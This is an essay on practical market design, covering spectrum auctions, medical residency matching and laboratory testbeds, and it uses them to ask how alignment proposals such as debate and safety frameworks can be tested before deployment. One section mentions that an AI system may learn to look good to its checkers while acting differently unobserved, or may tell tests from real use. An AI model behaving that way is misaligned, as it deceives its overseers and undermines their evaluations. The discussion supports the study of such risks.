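# What practical market design teaches about taking alignment proposals from theory to deployment

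## What market designers do, and why alignment proposals resemble their designs

Market design is the branch of economics that builds and repairs rules for actual use, such as the rules by which a government sells radio frequencies or hospitals take on new doctors. Economists call such a set of rules a mechanism, which turns what participants report or do into an outcome. *An invitation to market design* (Kominers, Teytelboym and Crawford, 2017) mentions rules as short as the swipe that accepts a date on a phone app and as long as the dozens of pages common in spectrum auctions. Since the 1990s economists have put many mechanisms into use, usually after some testing, and some still failed in ways the tests had not shown. That record matters for AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their developers and users intend, because several alignment proposals are also mechanisms.

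### New Zealand's spectrum sales

According to Crandall's *New Zealand Spectrum Policy* (1998), the New Zealand government began selling rights to radio frequencies in 1989 through sealed-bid, second-price auctions. In these auctions, bidders submit secret bids, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Some of the results looked absurd. McAfee's *Auction Design for the Real World* gives figures that the economist John McMillan published in 1994: one buyer bid NZ$100,000 and paid NZ$6, and another bid NZ$7 million and paid NZ$5,000. The government had not set a reserve price, the minimum a seller will accept.

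Official records support this account. For one block of cellular frequencies, NZ Gazette's *Government Notices* (1990) list a top bid of $85,552,101 and a second bid of $25,200,000. BellSouth paid the second amount, according to Radio Spectrum Management's *Tender 2 results*. The neighbouring block, almost the same width, went to Telecom for $5,000. This is probably the sale behind McMillan's second figure. After court action, the government offered that block again in 1993, at slightly shifted frequencies, and Radio Spectrum Management's *Tender 5 results* list the new price as $13 million.

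The format nonetheless had a sound basis in theory. Suppose two firms bid for one licence, worth 100 to firm A and 60 to firm B. If both bid honestly, A wins, pays 60 and comes out 40 ahead. If A had bid 80 or 500, it would still have won and paid 60. If it had bid 50, it would have lost the licence and the gain of 40. B can win only by bidding above 100, and would then pay 100 for something worth 60 to it. A firm's bid determines whether it wins but not what it pays, so a dishonest bid can change the outcome only by losing the firm a licence worth more than the price or winning it one worth less. Economists call a mechanism strategy-proof when, as here, honest reporting is best whatever the others do.

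A mechanism is incentive compatible in the weaker sense when honest reporting is each participant's best choice given what the others are expected to do. Suppose the same two firms compete, but the winner pays half of its own bid. Each firm thinks the other's value is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100, and expects the other to bid honestly. A firm with value *v* that bids *b* then wins with probability *b*/100 and gains *v* − *b*/2 if it wins. Its expected gain is *b*(*v* − *b*/2)/100, which peaks at *b* = *v*, so the firm does best to bid its true value. This result depends on A not knowing B's bid. If A, whose value is 100, finds out that B will bid 60, it does better to bid 61 and pay 30.50 than to bid 100 and pay 50.

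Some mechanisms fail even the weaker test. McAfee notes that an American auction of permits to emit sulphur dioxide paired the highest bid with the lowest asking price, and the buyer paid its own bid. The seller who asked for the least therefore received the highest price. Sellers asked for very little, buyers also bid low, and nobody could tell from the bids what a permit was worth.

New Zealand's experience did not contradict the second-price theorem. The theorem shows that bidders do best by bidding honestly, but it does not guarantee any particular price, which depends on how much the runner-up wants the licence. If A values the licence at 100 and B at 6, A pays 6. With a reserve of 40, A would pay 40, and honest bidding would still be the best policy. In the textbook case of two bidders whose values are spread evenly between 0 and 100, the seller earns about 33 on average without a reserve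 and about 42 with a reserve of 50, although one time in four neither bidder meets the reserve and the licence stays unsold. Auction theorists had worked this out by the early 1980s, so the government left out a part of the theory that would have helped.

A second gap was that the proof covers the sale of one item, and New Zealand was selling many similar ones at the same time. McAfee describes a sale of seven television licences in which the Totalisator Agency Board, a betting agency, bid $401,000 on each of six and won one. The seventh went to a bidder who offered $255,124. The Board would have won that licence with the same bid, so the licences apparently did not all go to the firms that valued them most. A firm that wants two of the seven licences has no bid that is best whatever the others do. If it bids its true value on all seven, it may win too many, and if it bids on only two, it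 may miss the ones that sell for less.

The second-price format also caused embarrassment, because anyone could see the gap between what the winner was willing to pay and what the winner paid. *The Economist as Engineer* (Roth 2002) cites McMillan's view that this experience made a second-price format politically unwise for the American spectrum auctions of 1994. New Zealand moved away from the format too. Radio Spectrum Management's *About spectrum auctions* dates the country's first auction to 1996, after the early tenders, and describes the early auctions as simultaneous and ascending, meaning that all lots stay open together over repeated rounds until nobody wants to bid again.

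New Zealand's auctions may have lost less revenue than the NZ$6 sale suggests. Crandall found that the country's cellular prices were very similar to those from American auctions after adjusting for demographic differences. This comparison is useful because Crandall had less stake in the American format than McAfee, who had helped to propose it. However, it does not address the misallocated television licences or the politics.

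### Roth's case for engineering

Alvin Roth, the economist who led the redesign of the American doctors' match, drew a general lesson from cases like these by comparing market design to bridge building. The simplest model of a suspension bridge, which assumes perfectly rigid beams and no force except gravity, is elegant and general. Engineers designing a real bridge must also account for the properties of its metal, the soil under it, and sideways pressure from wind and water. Many of the resulting questions can't be solved on paper, so engineers study them with physical and computer models. Roth argued that market designers likewise have "a responsibility for detail", which requires experiments and computation alongside game theory, the mathematics of strategic behaviour.

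A small detail proved expensive when Australia sold two satellite-television licences by sealed bid. The auction required no deposits, and if a winner withdrew, the licence passed to the next-highest bid. One newcomer filed many bids at different prices, then withdrew the highest ones in turn. By McAfee's figures, it got the two licences for A$117 million and A$77 million instead of A$212 million and A$177 million. California's electricity market had trouble because its parts fitted together badly. Roth writes that economists designed some parts while others stayed under regulation, and that utility companies came close to bankruptcy when wholesale prices rose far above the regulated prices consumers paid.

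Roth's own field was matching, where no money changes hands in the assignment itself. Suppose a clearinghouse sends a doctor to City Hospital, but the doctor would rather work at County Hospital, and County would rather have this doctor than one of those it received. The two then have a reason to ignore the clearinghouse and make a private deal. A matching is stable if no two parties would both rather be matched to each other than to the partners they have. Roth points out that instability is easy to discover, since a doctor with an offer from a third-choice hospital needs only two phone calls to check whether either preferred hospital would make an offer. In a simple model, a stable matching always exists, but it may not when married couples look for jobs in pairs, as they do in the American match. Roth therefore had to build a procedure that would work well without a theorem to guarantee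 it.

Theory still matters, since the longer bridges rest on the same simple physics. Roth also wanted designers to record what they did in enough detail for others to learn from it. He offered surgery as a warning, because for centuries England left it to a company of barbers, who were good with blades but had little connection to medicine. The weakness of the bridge comparison is that it gives no method for identifying the critical detail before a failure, though somebody can always name it afterward. Designers therefore have to rely on tests to find it.

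### Four kinds of evidence

Market designers draw on theory, simulation, testbeds and pilots, and New Zealand is a convenient case for seeing what each might have caught.

A proof covers every situation that meets its assumptions, including ones nobody has tried, but gives no information about other situations. For example, the second-price theorem shows that bidders cannot gain by bidding dishonestly on a single licence, but it could not show that auctioning seven licences at once would be a different problem.

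A simulation is a run of the mechanism on a computer with programmed participants or recorded data. A designer can quickly rerun it thousands of times, varying the number of bidders or the spread of their values. Even a crude simulation would have revealed the NZ$6 problem if it had included a licence that only one bidder valued highly. But programmed bidders follow only the strategies that somebody thought to program, so a simulated newcomer would not have used the Australian ladder of bids unless somebody had thought of it first. Recorded data can also mislead, because people may have shaped their past reports to suit the old rules and may report quite differently under new ones. Roth worried about this in the doctors' match.

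In a testbed, paid participants use a small, controlled version of the mechanism before launch and can try things the designer never considered. To build one, the designer must also settle every rule. Plott (1994), in *Market architectures, institutional landscapes and testbed experiments*, describes how "paper processes", mechanisms that exist only in journals, become working ones that people can study and modify. Charles Plott, who has designed auctions for water rights, fishing rights and fleets of cars, told Caltech Magazine in *The Science of Economics* (2015) that "you can't imagine exactly what has to be done until you actually see it." A testbed with seven similar licences and bidders who wanted one or two each would very likely have reproduced the Totalisator Board's trouble within an afternoon. The politics would have been harder to reproduce, because voters don't take part in laboratory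 tests.

A pilot is a limited launch with real participants and real stakes, and its results decide whether the mechanism goes further. New Zealand could have run one in 1990. Its tender that year included fourteen television licences for Queenstown, a small resort town, and six of them sold for $102 or less. Instead of selling everything in one tender, the government could have sold those licences first, looked at the prices, and added a reserve price before selling the cellular bands. But pilots are slow and can be hard to undo, and they may end before participants discover how to exploit the rules. Time is a serious constraint in market design. In the three large design efforts that Roth discusses, only about a year passed between commission and delivery.

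Experimental economists often compare the testbed to a wind tunnel, where engineers try out a model aircraft before anyone flies the real one. Kiesling (2007) finds the metaphor apt. On this view, a test should capture the most salient features of the real setting but need not capture them all, and it is useful partly because it exposes consequences that neither the experimenter nor the policy maker could have foreseen. That seems right, but somebody has to decide which features are salient, and they may leave out one that matters. The New Zealand government, for example, would presumably not have included newspaper coverage.

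The issue here is external validity, the degree to which a result found in a test also holds in the setting where the mechanism will be used. In one matching experiment that Roth reports, participants earned between $4 and $16 for a successful match, whereas a first hospital post can shape a career. The experiment alone cannot show whether people would behave the same way when their careers are at stake.

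How much an experiment's external validity matters depends on who will use the results. In the 1980s Roth sorted laboratory experiments into those addressed to theorists, those that search for facts, and those meant for whispering "in the ears of princes", meaning policy makers. Theorists can accept a very artificial set-up, because a general theory ought to hold there too. Fact-finders want to know what people do in situations where theory gives no clear prediction. Policy makers have the least time to wait for evidence of external validity, but they need it most because they are about to apply the rules to people outside the laboratory.

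### Alignment proposals as mechanisms

An AI system can depart from its developers' intentions in ordinary ways, such as misreading an instruction. A harder problem is that it may learn to look good to whoever checks it, but behave differently where nobody checks or where the checker can't follow the work. Much alignment research tries to change the system directly, for instance through its training data, or to read its internal workings, and these efforts are not mechanisms in the economist's sense.

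Other alignment proposals resemble market designs because they set rules meant to make honesty worthwhile for an AI system, a judge or a company. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a weaker judge, in the hope that a lie loses because the opponent can expose it. A safety framework is an AI company's published rules on which risks it tests for and what it does when a threshold is reached. Because the rules are public, outsiders can notice when the company breaks them. Like the second-price auction, both proposals rest on an argument that honesty is the best policy under certain assumptions about the participants. Both also raise the kind of questions that New Zealand's officials might have asked about reserve prices and about selling many licences at once.

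The comparison is about how to find out whether such rules work before relying on them, not about whether AI systems are like bidders. They plainly differ in one respect. A telecoms firm arrives at an auction knowing roughly what a licence is worth to it, whereas an AI system acquires its dispositions in training. If the mechanism supplies the training signal, its rules help shape the participant they are supposed to govern. A proof that honesty earns the highest score then leaves open whether training will produce an honest system or one that has found another way to score well.

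The wind tunnel analogy is also imperfect here, because participants, unlike air, can behave differently when they are being tested. Paid participants know they are in an experiment, and an AI system may be able to tell a test from real use and act accordingly. Whether results from testbeds and pilots carry over to such participants is still an empirical question, and the answer could vary by mechanism. Safety frameworks probably fit the comparison with market design best, since their participants are companies with money at stake and lawyers to read the rules.

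## Matching new doctors to hospitals

Medical graduates in the United States start work as residents, doctors who train in a hospital for several years. In the early twentieth century hospitals competed for them by making offers a little earlier each year. By the 1940s students typically signed contracts two years before the job began, according to Roth and Peranson's *The Redesign of the Matching Market for American Physicians* (1999). Economists call this unraveling. Kominers and colleagues explain that all the hospitals wanted offers to come later, but each also wanted to secure the best students before the others could. Students had to accept posts before they had seen much of medicine, and many posts turned out not to suit them.

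In 1945 the medical schools' association tried to make all hospitals send their offers on the same day. This partly stopped offers from drifting earlier, but hospitals and students frantically made and remade deals by telephone, and many posts were still empty at the end of the day. In the early 1950s the market moved to a clearinghouse. Students and hospitals ranked each other, and a fixed procedure turned the rankings into assignments.

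### How deferred acceptance works

The procedure was a version of what economists now call deferred acceptance, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley first studied formally in 1962. Suppose three doctors want jobs at three hospitals with one post each, and everyone submits these lists:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | City | County | Mercy |
| Ben | City | County | Mercy |
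| Chloe | County | Mercy | City |
| City | Ben | Ana | Chloe |
| County | Ben | Ana | Chloe |
| Mercy | Ben | Chloe | Ana |

In the first round, each doctor applies to the hospital at the top of their list. City receives applications from Ana and Ben, holds Ben's and rejects Ana's. County holds Chloe's. In the second round, Ana applies to County, which prefers her to Chloe, so it holds Ana's application and rejects Chloe's. In the third round, Chloe applies to Mercy, which has no other applicant. Every doctor's application is now held, so the matches become final. Ben goes to City, Ana to County and Chloe to Mercy.

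The result is stable, meaning that no doctor and hospital would both prefer each other to their assigned matches. Ana would rather have City, but City turned Ana down for a doctor it liked better, and a hospital replaces a doctor only with one it prefers. The same reasoning works for any number of doctors and hospitals. Doctors can also safely rank hospitals in their true order of preference. Ana lost nothing by trying City first, because County was only holding Chloe's application and could still drop it.

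### Edinburgh and Newcastle

British medical students had the same trouble in the 1960s, when hospitals were hiring them up to a year and a half before graduation. After a Royal Commission investigated, many regions set up clearinghouses. Nobody yet knew that the choice of algorithm mattered, so each region devised its own. *The Dynamics of Reorganization in Matching Markets*, by Kagel and Roth, describes how the clearinghouses fared.

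Newcastle's 1967 scheme multiplied each student's ranking of a hospital by that hospital's ranking of the student, then filled posts starting with the lowest product. In the lists above, Ben and City rank each other first, so their product is 1 and they match. Chloe ranks County first and County ranks her third, for a product of 3, while Ana and County rank each other second, for a product of 4. Chloe therefore gets County and Ana gets Mercy, even though Ana and County both prefer each other to the matches they were given.

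Ana could have avoided this by falsely ranking County first, which would have lowered the product to 2. It would have been safer to agree with County in advance that each would rank the other first. Many people in Newcastle evidently did that. By 1981, when the region abandoned the scheme, 80 percent of the lists from both students and hospitals named only one choice, and the choice was mutual. Birmingham's scheme was nearly identical and also failed. Edinburgh had started with a priority scheme too, but in 1969 it switched to one that produced stable matchings, and Cardiff adopted a stable scheme around 1971. Both stable schemes were still running three decades later.

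American administrators had good reasons to doubt that they could conclude much about the United States from this comparison. The British regions filled hundreds of posts a year at most, while the American match filled about 20,000. British posts belonged to the health service, which could make participation compulsory, and the students in a region all came from one medical school. The British cities also differed in size and local culture, and such differences might have determined which schemes survived. The wider record was not entirely consistent either, since some unstable schemes had lasted and Vancouver's law firms abandoned a stable one in 1995.

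### The same market with two algorithms

Kagel and Roth studied the question in the laboratory, where they could change only the algorithm. Each session had twelve participants, mostly students, with six playing firms and six playing workers. Half of each group were "high productivity" and half "low". Participants earned about $15 for matching with a high partner, about $5 for matching with a low partner, and nothing if they went unmatched. Private adjustments to these payoffs, of up to $1 either way, gave each participant a slightly different order of preference.

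Each market had three periods. Matching cost each partner $2 in the first period, $1 in the second and nothing in the third. A firm could make only one offer per period, so if everyone waited until the last period, some firms were bound to make offers to the same worker, and those the worker rejected would hire no one. Participants played the first ten markets this way. In markets 11 to 25, a clearinghouse ran the last period for anyone still unmatched. Three sessions used Newcastle's algorithm and three used deferred acceptance, with identical instructions.

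Unraveling appeared quickly, and early matches cost the group an average of $5.46 per market in the first five markets and $7.74 in the next five. Both clearinghouses reduced this cost immediately, but by the last five markets it was $1.74 under deferred acceptance and $6.14 under Newcastle's algorithm.

The experiment also recorded how the change came about, which nobody could observe in the field because people hide early deals that break the rules. Roth had expected most participants to try a new clearinghouse and then stay or leave depending on how they fared. Instead, the high firms and workers kept trying to match early, and many reached the clearinghouse only because an early offer had fallen through. Under deferred acceptance they found that waiting was safe, because only one high participant in 270 went unmatched. From market 20 on, high workers refused every first-period offer.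 Firms changed more slowly, and in the last ten markets just over 60 percent of the available high firms still made second-period offers, but workers accepted only about half of those offers. Under Newcastle's algorithm, all the available high firms made second-period offers, and workers accepted nearly all of them.

Kagel and Roth concluded that people who reorganise a market usually spend most of their effort on employers, and might do well to give workers more attention.

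The result comes from only six sessions, and it depended on the stakes. In earlier sessions, a match between two high participants had paid $5 less, so a poor match meant a smaller loss. In those sessions, early matching fell and stayed low under both algorithms. That may help explain why some unstable schemes survived in practice. The experiment makes it much more likely that instability caused Newcastle's failure, but it does not show that instability ruins every market.

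### The redesign of the American match

By the mid-1990s many American students suspected that the match favoured hospitals and that clever applicants could game it. Student groups and the consumer organisation Public Citizen called for changes. In 1995 the board of the National Resident Matching Program, which runs the match, commissioned Roth to design a new algorithm and compare it with the old one.

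The students had a point in theory. Suppose two doctors each prefer the hospital that prefers the other doctor. Both possible assignments are then stable, and whichever side proposes, whether doctors by applying or hospitals by making offers, gets its first choices. The American algorithm had developed from the version in which hospitals propose. But nobody could tell from the theory how many of 20,000 doctors this affected, and its theorems did not strictly apply to a market with couples.

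When couples look for jobs together, there may be no stable matching, meaning one that nobody has a reason to break. Suppose City and County hospitals have one post each. Dan and Eve will take jobs only together, Dan at City and Eve at County. Frank is single and prefers City to County. City prefers Dan to Frank, but County prefers Frank to Eve. If the couple get the posts, County would rather hire Frank, who has no job and would accept. Eve then loses her post, so Dan leaves too, and Frank moves to the vacancy at City. That leaves County empty, so the couple can come back, since City prefers Dan to Frank. Every other possible assignment also gives somebody a reason to break it. Couples also need to rank pairs of posts, which an ordinary list does not allow (course places at Wharton raised a similar problem).

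The real market also had other links between posts. Some applicants needed a first-year post to go with a second-year one, some programmes handed unfilled posts to other programmes, and some wanted an even number of residents. Roth and Peranson built an algorithm that favoured applicants as far as these constraints allowed. They ran the old and new algorithms on the preference lists that applicants and hospitals had submitted in 1987 and from 1993 to 1996.

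The differences were in the direction the simple theory predicted, but they were small, and very few participants could have gained by misreporting. Roth and Peranson traced this to the cost of interviews. Two stable matchings can differ only if some doctors and hospitals can trade partners around a closed loop, as with the two doctors above. Each doctor in the loop must have interviewed at the next hospital along. Such loops are rare when applicants visit only a small fraction of the programmes.

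The old rules might have influenced how people filled out the old lists, so Roth and Peranson also computed outcomes for artificial markets in which they knew the true preferences. As these markets grew, the set of stable matchings shrank, as long as the number of interviews per applicant stayed low. The board adopted the new algorithm in May 1997 and first used it in March 1998. According to Kominers and colleagues, as of 2017 it had found a stable matching every year.

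### A stable match that collapsed

Gastroenterologists, who treat the digestive system, train for their specialty as fellows after a residency in internal medicine. From 1986 they had their own match, which also produced stable matchings. It worked for about ten years and then collapsed between 1996 and 1999, as Niederle and Roth document in *The Gastroenterology Fellowship Market*. In 1996 the profession began a planned cut of 25 to 50 percent in fellowship posts, and about 300 remained on offer that year. The number of applicants fell even faster, so the ratio dropped from at least 1.3 applicants per post to 0.9. The match had 213 posts left in 1997, 99 in 1998 and only 14 in 1999. Hospitals again began hiring earlier, until interviews took place some 20 months before the job began, and fellows became more likely to stay at the hospital where they had done their residency.

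In *The collapse of a medical labor clearinghouse*, McKinney, Niederle and Roth (2004) suspected that the gastroenterology match collapsed because hospitals knew something applicants didn't. Applicants knew that posts had been cut and expected a hard year, but only the hospitals could see how few applications had arrived. Hospitals therefore had a reason to make early offers, and applicants, who did not know how scarce they were, had a reason to accept them. Some gastroenterologists concluded instead that a match works only when applicants outnumber posts.

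Their experiment resembled Kagel and Roth's. After fifteen markets without a clearinghouse and fifteen with one, the experimenters removed two of the four high workers. Over the next five markets, early matches among high participants rose to 24 percent in sessions where everybody knew about the removal, and to 47 percent, close to the level before the clearinghouse opened, where only the firms knew. Sessions with a steady, known shortage of workers showed no such damage, which counts against the view that a match needs surplus applicants. Niederle, Roth and Ünver later used a model and an experiment to show that inefficiently early matching needs a surplus of applicants and a shortage of good ones (*Unraveling Results from Comparable Demand and Supply*, 2010). Gastroenterology was in roughly that position soon after 1996, when applicants again outnumbered posts but programmes still thought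 good applicants were scarce.

Unlike the real market, the laboratory market recovered, and within fifteen markets about 80 percent of the high participants were matching late again. The laboratory clearinghouse stayed open whatever happened, and participants could try it again minutes later. Real programmes could try only once a year, and each programme that withdrew its posts gave applicants less reason to wait for the match. The experiment was probably right about what started the collapse, but it left out the yearly wait and the withdrawals that made the collapse last.

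When the profession considered a new match, programme directors feared that rivals would hire the best candidates before it took place by making exploding offers, which an applicant must accept or refuse on the spot. Niederle and Roth (2009), in *Market Culture*, tested rules that might prevent this. In their experiment, five firms and six applicants took part in twenty markets in a row. Firms learned the applicants' quality in three stages, so a firm that hired early was partly guessing. In one version, firms could make exploding offers and an acceptance was final. In another, all offers had to stay open. A third allowed exploding offers but let applicants back out of an acceptance for a small fee.

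With exploding offers and final acceptances, the first hire in all of the last 35 markets came before the applicants' quality was fully known, and in 71 percent it came after the first stage. No firm hired until all the information was in in 77 percent of markets where offers had to stay open, and in 60 percent of those where applicants could back out of an acceptance. The best firm earned 16 percent less with exploding offers than with open ones, while the second-weakest earned 45 percent more, so some of the weaker gastroenterology programmes may have had little reason to want a match.

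The profession's societies could not stop directors from making exploding offers, so after hearing about the experiment they adopted a rule that let applicants resign a post they had accepted early and enter the match instead. In June 2006 the new match attracted 121 of 154 eligible programmes and filled 98 percent of the posts on offer. (A survey in *The Gastroenterology Fellowship Match* (Niederle, Proctor and Roth, 2008) puts the number of programmes at 112.) Of the 58 programmes in the second year's match that answered a question about early offers, five had made any. The match has lasted, and Becker's ASC's *2026 gastroenterology fellowship match* reports that it filled 755 of 759 posts.

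The resignation rule and the clearinghouse were introduced together, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. The rule also works only if applicants are willing to use it. Applicants in the laboratory lost one point for backing out, but a young lawyer who breaks a promise to a federal judge may suffer for it throughout a career, and law students almost never do so. Niederle and Roth therefore predicted that changing the hiring date alone would not stop judges from hiring clerks early.

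### Honest reporting that people do not believe in

The redesigned American match is strategy-proof for applicants, apart from complications such as couples. Roth and Peranson's computer runs showed that hardly anyone could gain by misreporting, but they could not show whether students would believe this, and many apparently don't. Rees-Jones's *Suboptimal Behavior in Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* surveyed students at 23 medical schools and found that 17 percent described their lists as not truthful, and 5 percent gave strategic reasons. *Misunderstanding the Match* (Schnapp, Ulrich and colleagues, 2020) found that 63 percent of respondents at a single school expected their own competitiveness to influence their ranking at least moderately, although it shouldn't under deferred acceptance.

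Surveys depend on what people admit, and nobody can see a student's true preferences. Rees-Jones and Skowronek (2018), in *An Experimental Investigation of Preference Misrepresentation in the Residency Match*, avoided this problem by assigning the preferences themselves. In 2017, just after submitting their real lists, 1,714 students ranked five imaginary programmes, each worth a gift card of a stated value. The researchers told them that the standard match algorithm would decide the result. The best strategy was to list the programmes in order of value, but 23.3 percent of the students didn't. Most of these students put programmes in the wrong order, and others left some out. Students who misreported earned $18.20 on average, compared with $22.80 for those who ranked truthfully. Part of that gap reflects the randomly assigned test scores used in the experiment, since students with low scores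 both earned less and misreported more.

Students might take more care over a career than over a gift card. But these students were highly trained and had just used the same mechanism for real, so inexperience is a poor explanation. Misreporting also appears in real applications. In *Strategic Behavior in a Strategy Proof Environment*, Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer looked for applicants whose lists were obviously untruthful. They warn that the true number of untruthful lists may be much higher, because a list that merely puts the second choice first looks normal. They also found that surveys understate misreporting, which suggests that the 17 percent figure is too low.

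Better explanations help somewhat. In *Describing Deferred Acceptance and Strategyproofness to Participants*, Gonczarowski, Heffetz and colleagues (2024) taught 542 people about the mechanism in different ways. Of those who learned the usual step-by-step procedure, 76 percent could work out an outcome at the first attempt. But they scored only 56 percent on a test of whether they understood that a false list can't help them, barely above the 54 percent scored by people who had learned almost nothing. People given a "menu" description scored 71 percent. It explains that the other participants' lists determine which places a person can get, and that the person then receives whichever of those they ranked highest. In the example above, Ana's menu contains County and Mercy whatever she writes, so a false list could change her result only by giving her the one she likes less.

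Participants' behaviour changed less than their understanding. Those given the menu description ranked honestly 59 percent of the time, against 48 percent for those given almost no information. Most people who scored above roughly 75 to 80 percent on the test ranked honestly 80 to 100 percent of the time, but below that level a better score made little difference to honesty. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) cites two other experiments, in which about 72 percent and 45 to 55 percent of people reported truthfully.

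Designers can also change the procedure so that honesty is easier to recognise as the best policy. *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement* (2026) discusses a format in which students apply to one college at a time and learn each result before applying again. In experiments by Inácio Bó and Rustamdjan Hakimov, more people followed their true preferences in this format than when they had to submit a whole list, and the outcomes were more often stable. The paper attributes this to the simplicity of each round, in which the student only decides whether to try this college or that one next and can see that swapping the two affects nothing else. But the format weakens the guarantee, because applying in honest order is a student's best policy only if the others behave as expected.

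## The first United States spectrum auctions

Couples in the doctors' match want two posts together or neither. Airlines have a similar problem at crowded airports, because a slot to land in Chicago at nine is worth little without a slot to leave New York two hours earlier. From the late 1960s the American government capped hourly flights at a few busy airports, and committees of airlines shared out the slots by unanimous agreement. After deregulation in 1978 new airlines wanted slots too, and agreement became harder. In 1979 David Grether, Mark Isaac and Charles Plott proposed auctioning each slot separately and letting airlines trade afterwards. In 1982 Stephen Rassenti, Vernon Smith and Robert Bulfin proposed package bidding, in which an airline bids on a bundle of slots and wins either all of it or none. A computer then picks the compatible bids with the highest total.

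The package auction did well in laboratory tests with a few paid participants and a few slots, but the government never adopted it. Instead, from 1986, airlines kept the slots they held and could sell them to one another. It was also unclear how far such small tests could guide a bigger sale, because the number of possible packages grows so quickly with the number of items. Six items can form 63 packages, while the 99 licences in the first large American mobile-phone auction could form about 6 × 10²⁹, too many for any computer to check one by one.

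### The design of 1994

In August 1993 Congress and President Clinton authorised the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American radio and telecommunications, to auction licences. As McAfee, McMillan and Wilkie recall, the law required the first auction to begin within a year. The FCC had given licences away through hearings and lotteries. It now asked for proposals, and telephone companies hired economists to write them. Paul Milgrom and Robert Wilson worked for Pacific Bell and Preston McAfee for AirTouch, while John McMillan advised the FCC itself. The FCC chose the simultaneous ascending auction, a design close to what these theorists recommended. New Zealand later used it too.

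In each round, a firm may bid on any licences it is eligible for. The FCC then publishes every bid with the bidder's name, and the highest bid on each licence stands until another firm beats it by a minimum increment, typically 5 to 15 percent. Bidding stays open on every licence until a round passes with no new bid on any of them. A firm that is outbid on one licence can therefore switch to a similar one that is now cheaper. New Zealand's Totalisator Board could not do this when it bid for television licences, because it could not see the other bids.

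The obvious weakness is that firms would rather watch than bid, and the auction barely moves if everyone waits to see what the others want. Milgrom and Wilson suggested an activity rule, which makes a firm bid early to keep the right to bid later. The FCC measured a licence's size by the number of people in its area and counted a firm as active on every licence where it held the standing bid or made a new one. In the first phase of the 1994–95 mobile-phone auction, a firm's activity in each round capped its later activity at three times that amount. The multiple fell to one and a half in the second phase and to one in the third. A firm that hoped to win licences covering 30 million people therefore had to be active on at least 10 million at the start, 20 million in the middle and all 30 million at the end. Each firm also had five waivers from the rule, mainly in case it made a mistake in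 submitting a day's bids.

Firms could also withdraw a standing bid. The FCC then offered the licence again, usually at about the next-highest bid. If the licence sold for less than the withdrawn bid, the firm that had withdrawn paid the difference.

This rule was meant to ease what economists call the exposure problem, the risk of winning only part of a bundle. Suppose Northern values two neighbouring licences at 100 together but only 20 each on their own. One local firm values the eastern licence at 40, and another values the western licence at 70. Northern wins the eastern licence at 41. Adding the western licence would now be worth 80 to it, so it keeps bidding and wins that one at 71. It has paid 112 for a pair worth 100, a loss of 12, but stopping after the eastern licence would have lost it 21. Northern could avoid this risk by never bidding above 20 for either licence. But then the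 local firms would win both even if the western firm's value were only 50, when the pair would be worth 100 to Northern and 90 to the two firms combined.

Withdrawal helps Northern if the eastern firm is still willing to pay 40, because the penalty is then only 1. But that firm may have spent its money elsewhere, or the activity rule may have cut its right to bid. If the licence then sells for 15, the penalty is 26, and Northern is better off overpaying for the pair.

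Package bidding would solve this problem, since Northern could offer 100 for the pair and owe nothing unless it won both. But it creates a threshold problem for small bidders. Suppose Northern values the pair at 60 and bids 58 for it, while two local firms each want one licence, value it at 40, and have so far bid 15. The local firms should win, because the licences are worth 80 to them together. Their bids must total 59 to beat Northern, but neither firm can close the gap alone, since it would have to bid 44 for a licence it values at 40. Each hopes the other will make most of the increase, and if both hold back too long, Northern wins.

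The FCC did not allow package bidding in 1994. Objections included the threshold problem and the difficulty of computing the winners and explaining the result to bidders.

### What the Caltech testbeds did

During the debate over the design, experimenters at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) ran more than 130 test auctions for the FCC, another federal agency and others. Ledyard, Porter and Rangel (1997), two of whom had helped run the tests, later reviewed the data in *The Results of Some Tests of Mechanism Designs*. They wrote that for auctions this complex, a "huge gap" still separated what theorists had proved, what experimenters had shown and what designers did.

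The experiments were useful in more practical ways. *Laboratory Experimental Testbeds* (Plott, 1997) describes their use first in choosing broad rules, then in developing the software, and finally in running the early auctions. At the start it was not obvious that anyone could auction many licences at once by computer, or that bidders would cope. The Caltech group could show officials a working version with people bidding in it.

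Building a working version also raised questions that no auction model covers. For instance, a rule may require the auctioneer to conceal some information, but a blink of the computer screen can reveal it (Alexandrova 2008, *What Experimental Economics Teaches Us About Models*). Finding such a flaw requires watching people use the program.

A contractor supplied the FCC's own bidding program, and the Caltech testers could not see its code. They had to look for faults by running auctions on it and checking whether it followed the rules. These tests could not rule out every fault, because bidders might submit a combination of bids that nobody had tried. A Caltech team therefore stood by when the first auction opened on 25 July 1994.

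That auction, for ten nationwide paging licences, went smoothly. CEPA's *Spectrum auction note* quotes the economist Peter Cramton's 1995 account, according to which the auction took five days and raised $617 million, ten times the preliminary estimates. Cramton also wrote that the licences went to the firms that valued them most, but that is harder to know because firms don't publish what a licence is worth to them. In a laboratory, the experimenter assigns the values and so can calculate exactly how much of the possible gain an auction has achieved.

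When nobody knows what a licence is worth, the winner tends to be whoever has overestimated it most, which economists call the winner's curse. Open bidding ought to help, since each firm can see what others think the licence is worth. In a 1997 passage quoted by Alexandrova, Plott acknowledged that it was "simply unknown" how this would work with a sequence of bids and licences worth more together. Experiments had supported open bidding on its own, but none had measured its effect when combined with the other features of the FCC's auction.

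### Package bidding returns to the laboratory

Congress later told the FCC to find out whether its auction could accommodate package bids, according to *Theory, Experiment and the Federal Communications Commission Spectrum Auctions* by Banks, Olson and colleagues. A detailed test came about thirteen years after the first wave of experiments. *An Experimental Comparison of Flexible and Tiered Package Bidding* (Goeree, Holt and Ledyard, 2007), produced for the FCC, compared three formats. The first was the FCC's usual auction without packages. The second let participants bid on any package. The third was a tiered format that allowed bids only on single licences, three fixed regional groups of four, and a national package of twelve.

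Each auction had 18 licences and seven bidders, one national and six regional. Each licence was worth 20 percent more in a set of two than alone, 40 percent more in a set of three, and so on, so four licences worth 39 separately were worth about 62 together. For half the regional bidders, the experimenters deliberately split the four licences each preferred across two of the fixed regional groups. The participants had all taken part in similar experiments before. In each of 20 sessions, they played three practice auctions and six for money.

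| | Share of the possible value achieved | Licences unsold, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| No packages | 85.1% | 2.1 |
| Any package | 89.7% | 1.0 |
| Tiered packages | 92.9% and 94.0% in two versions | almost none |

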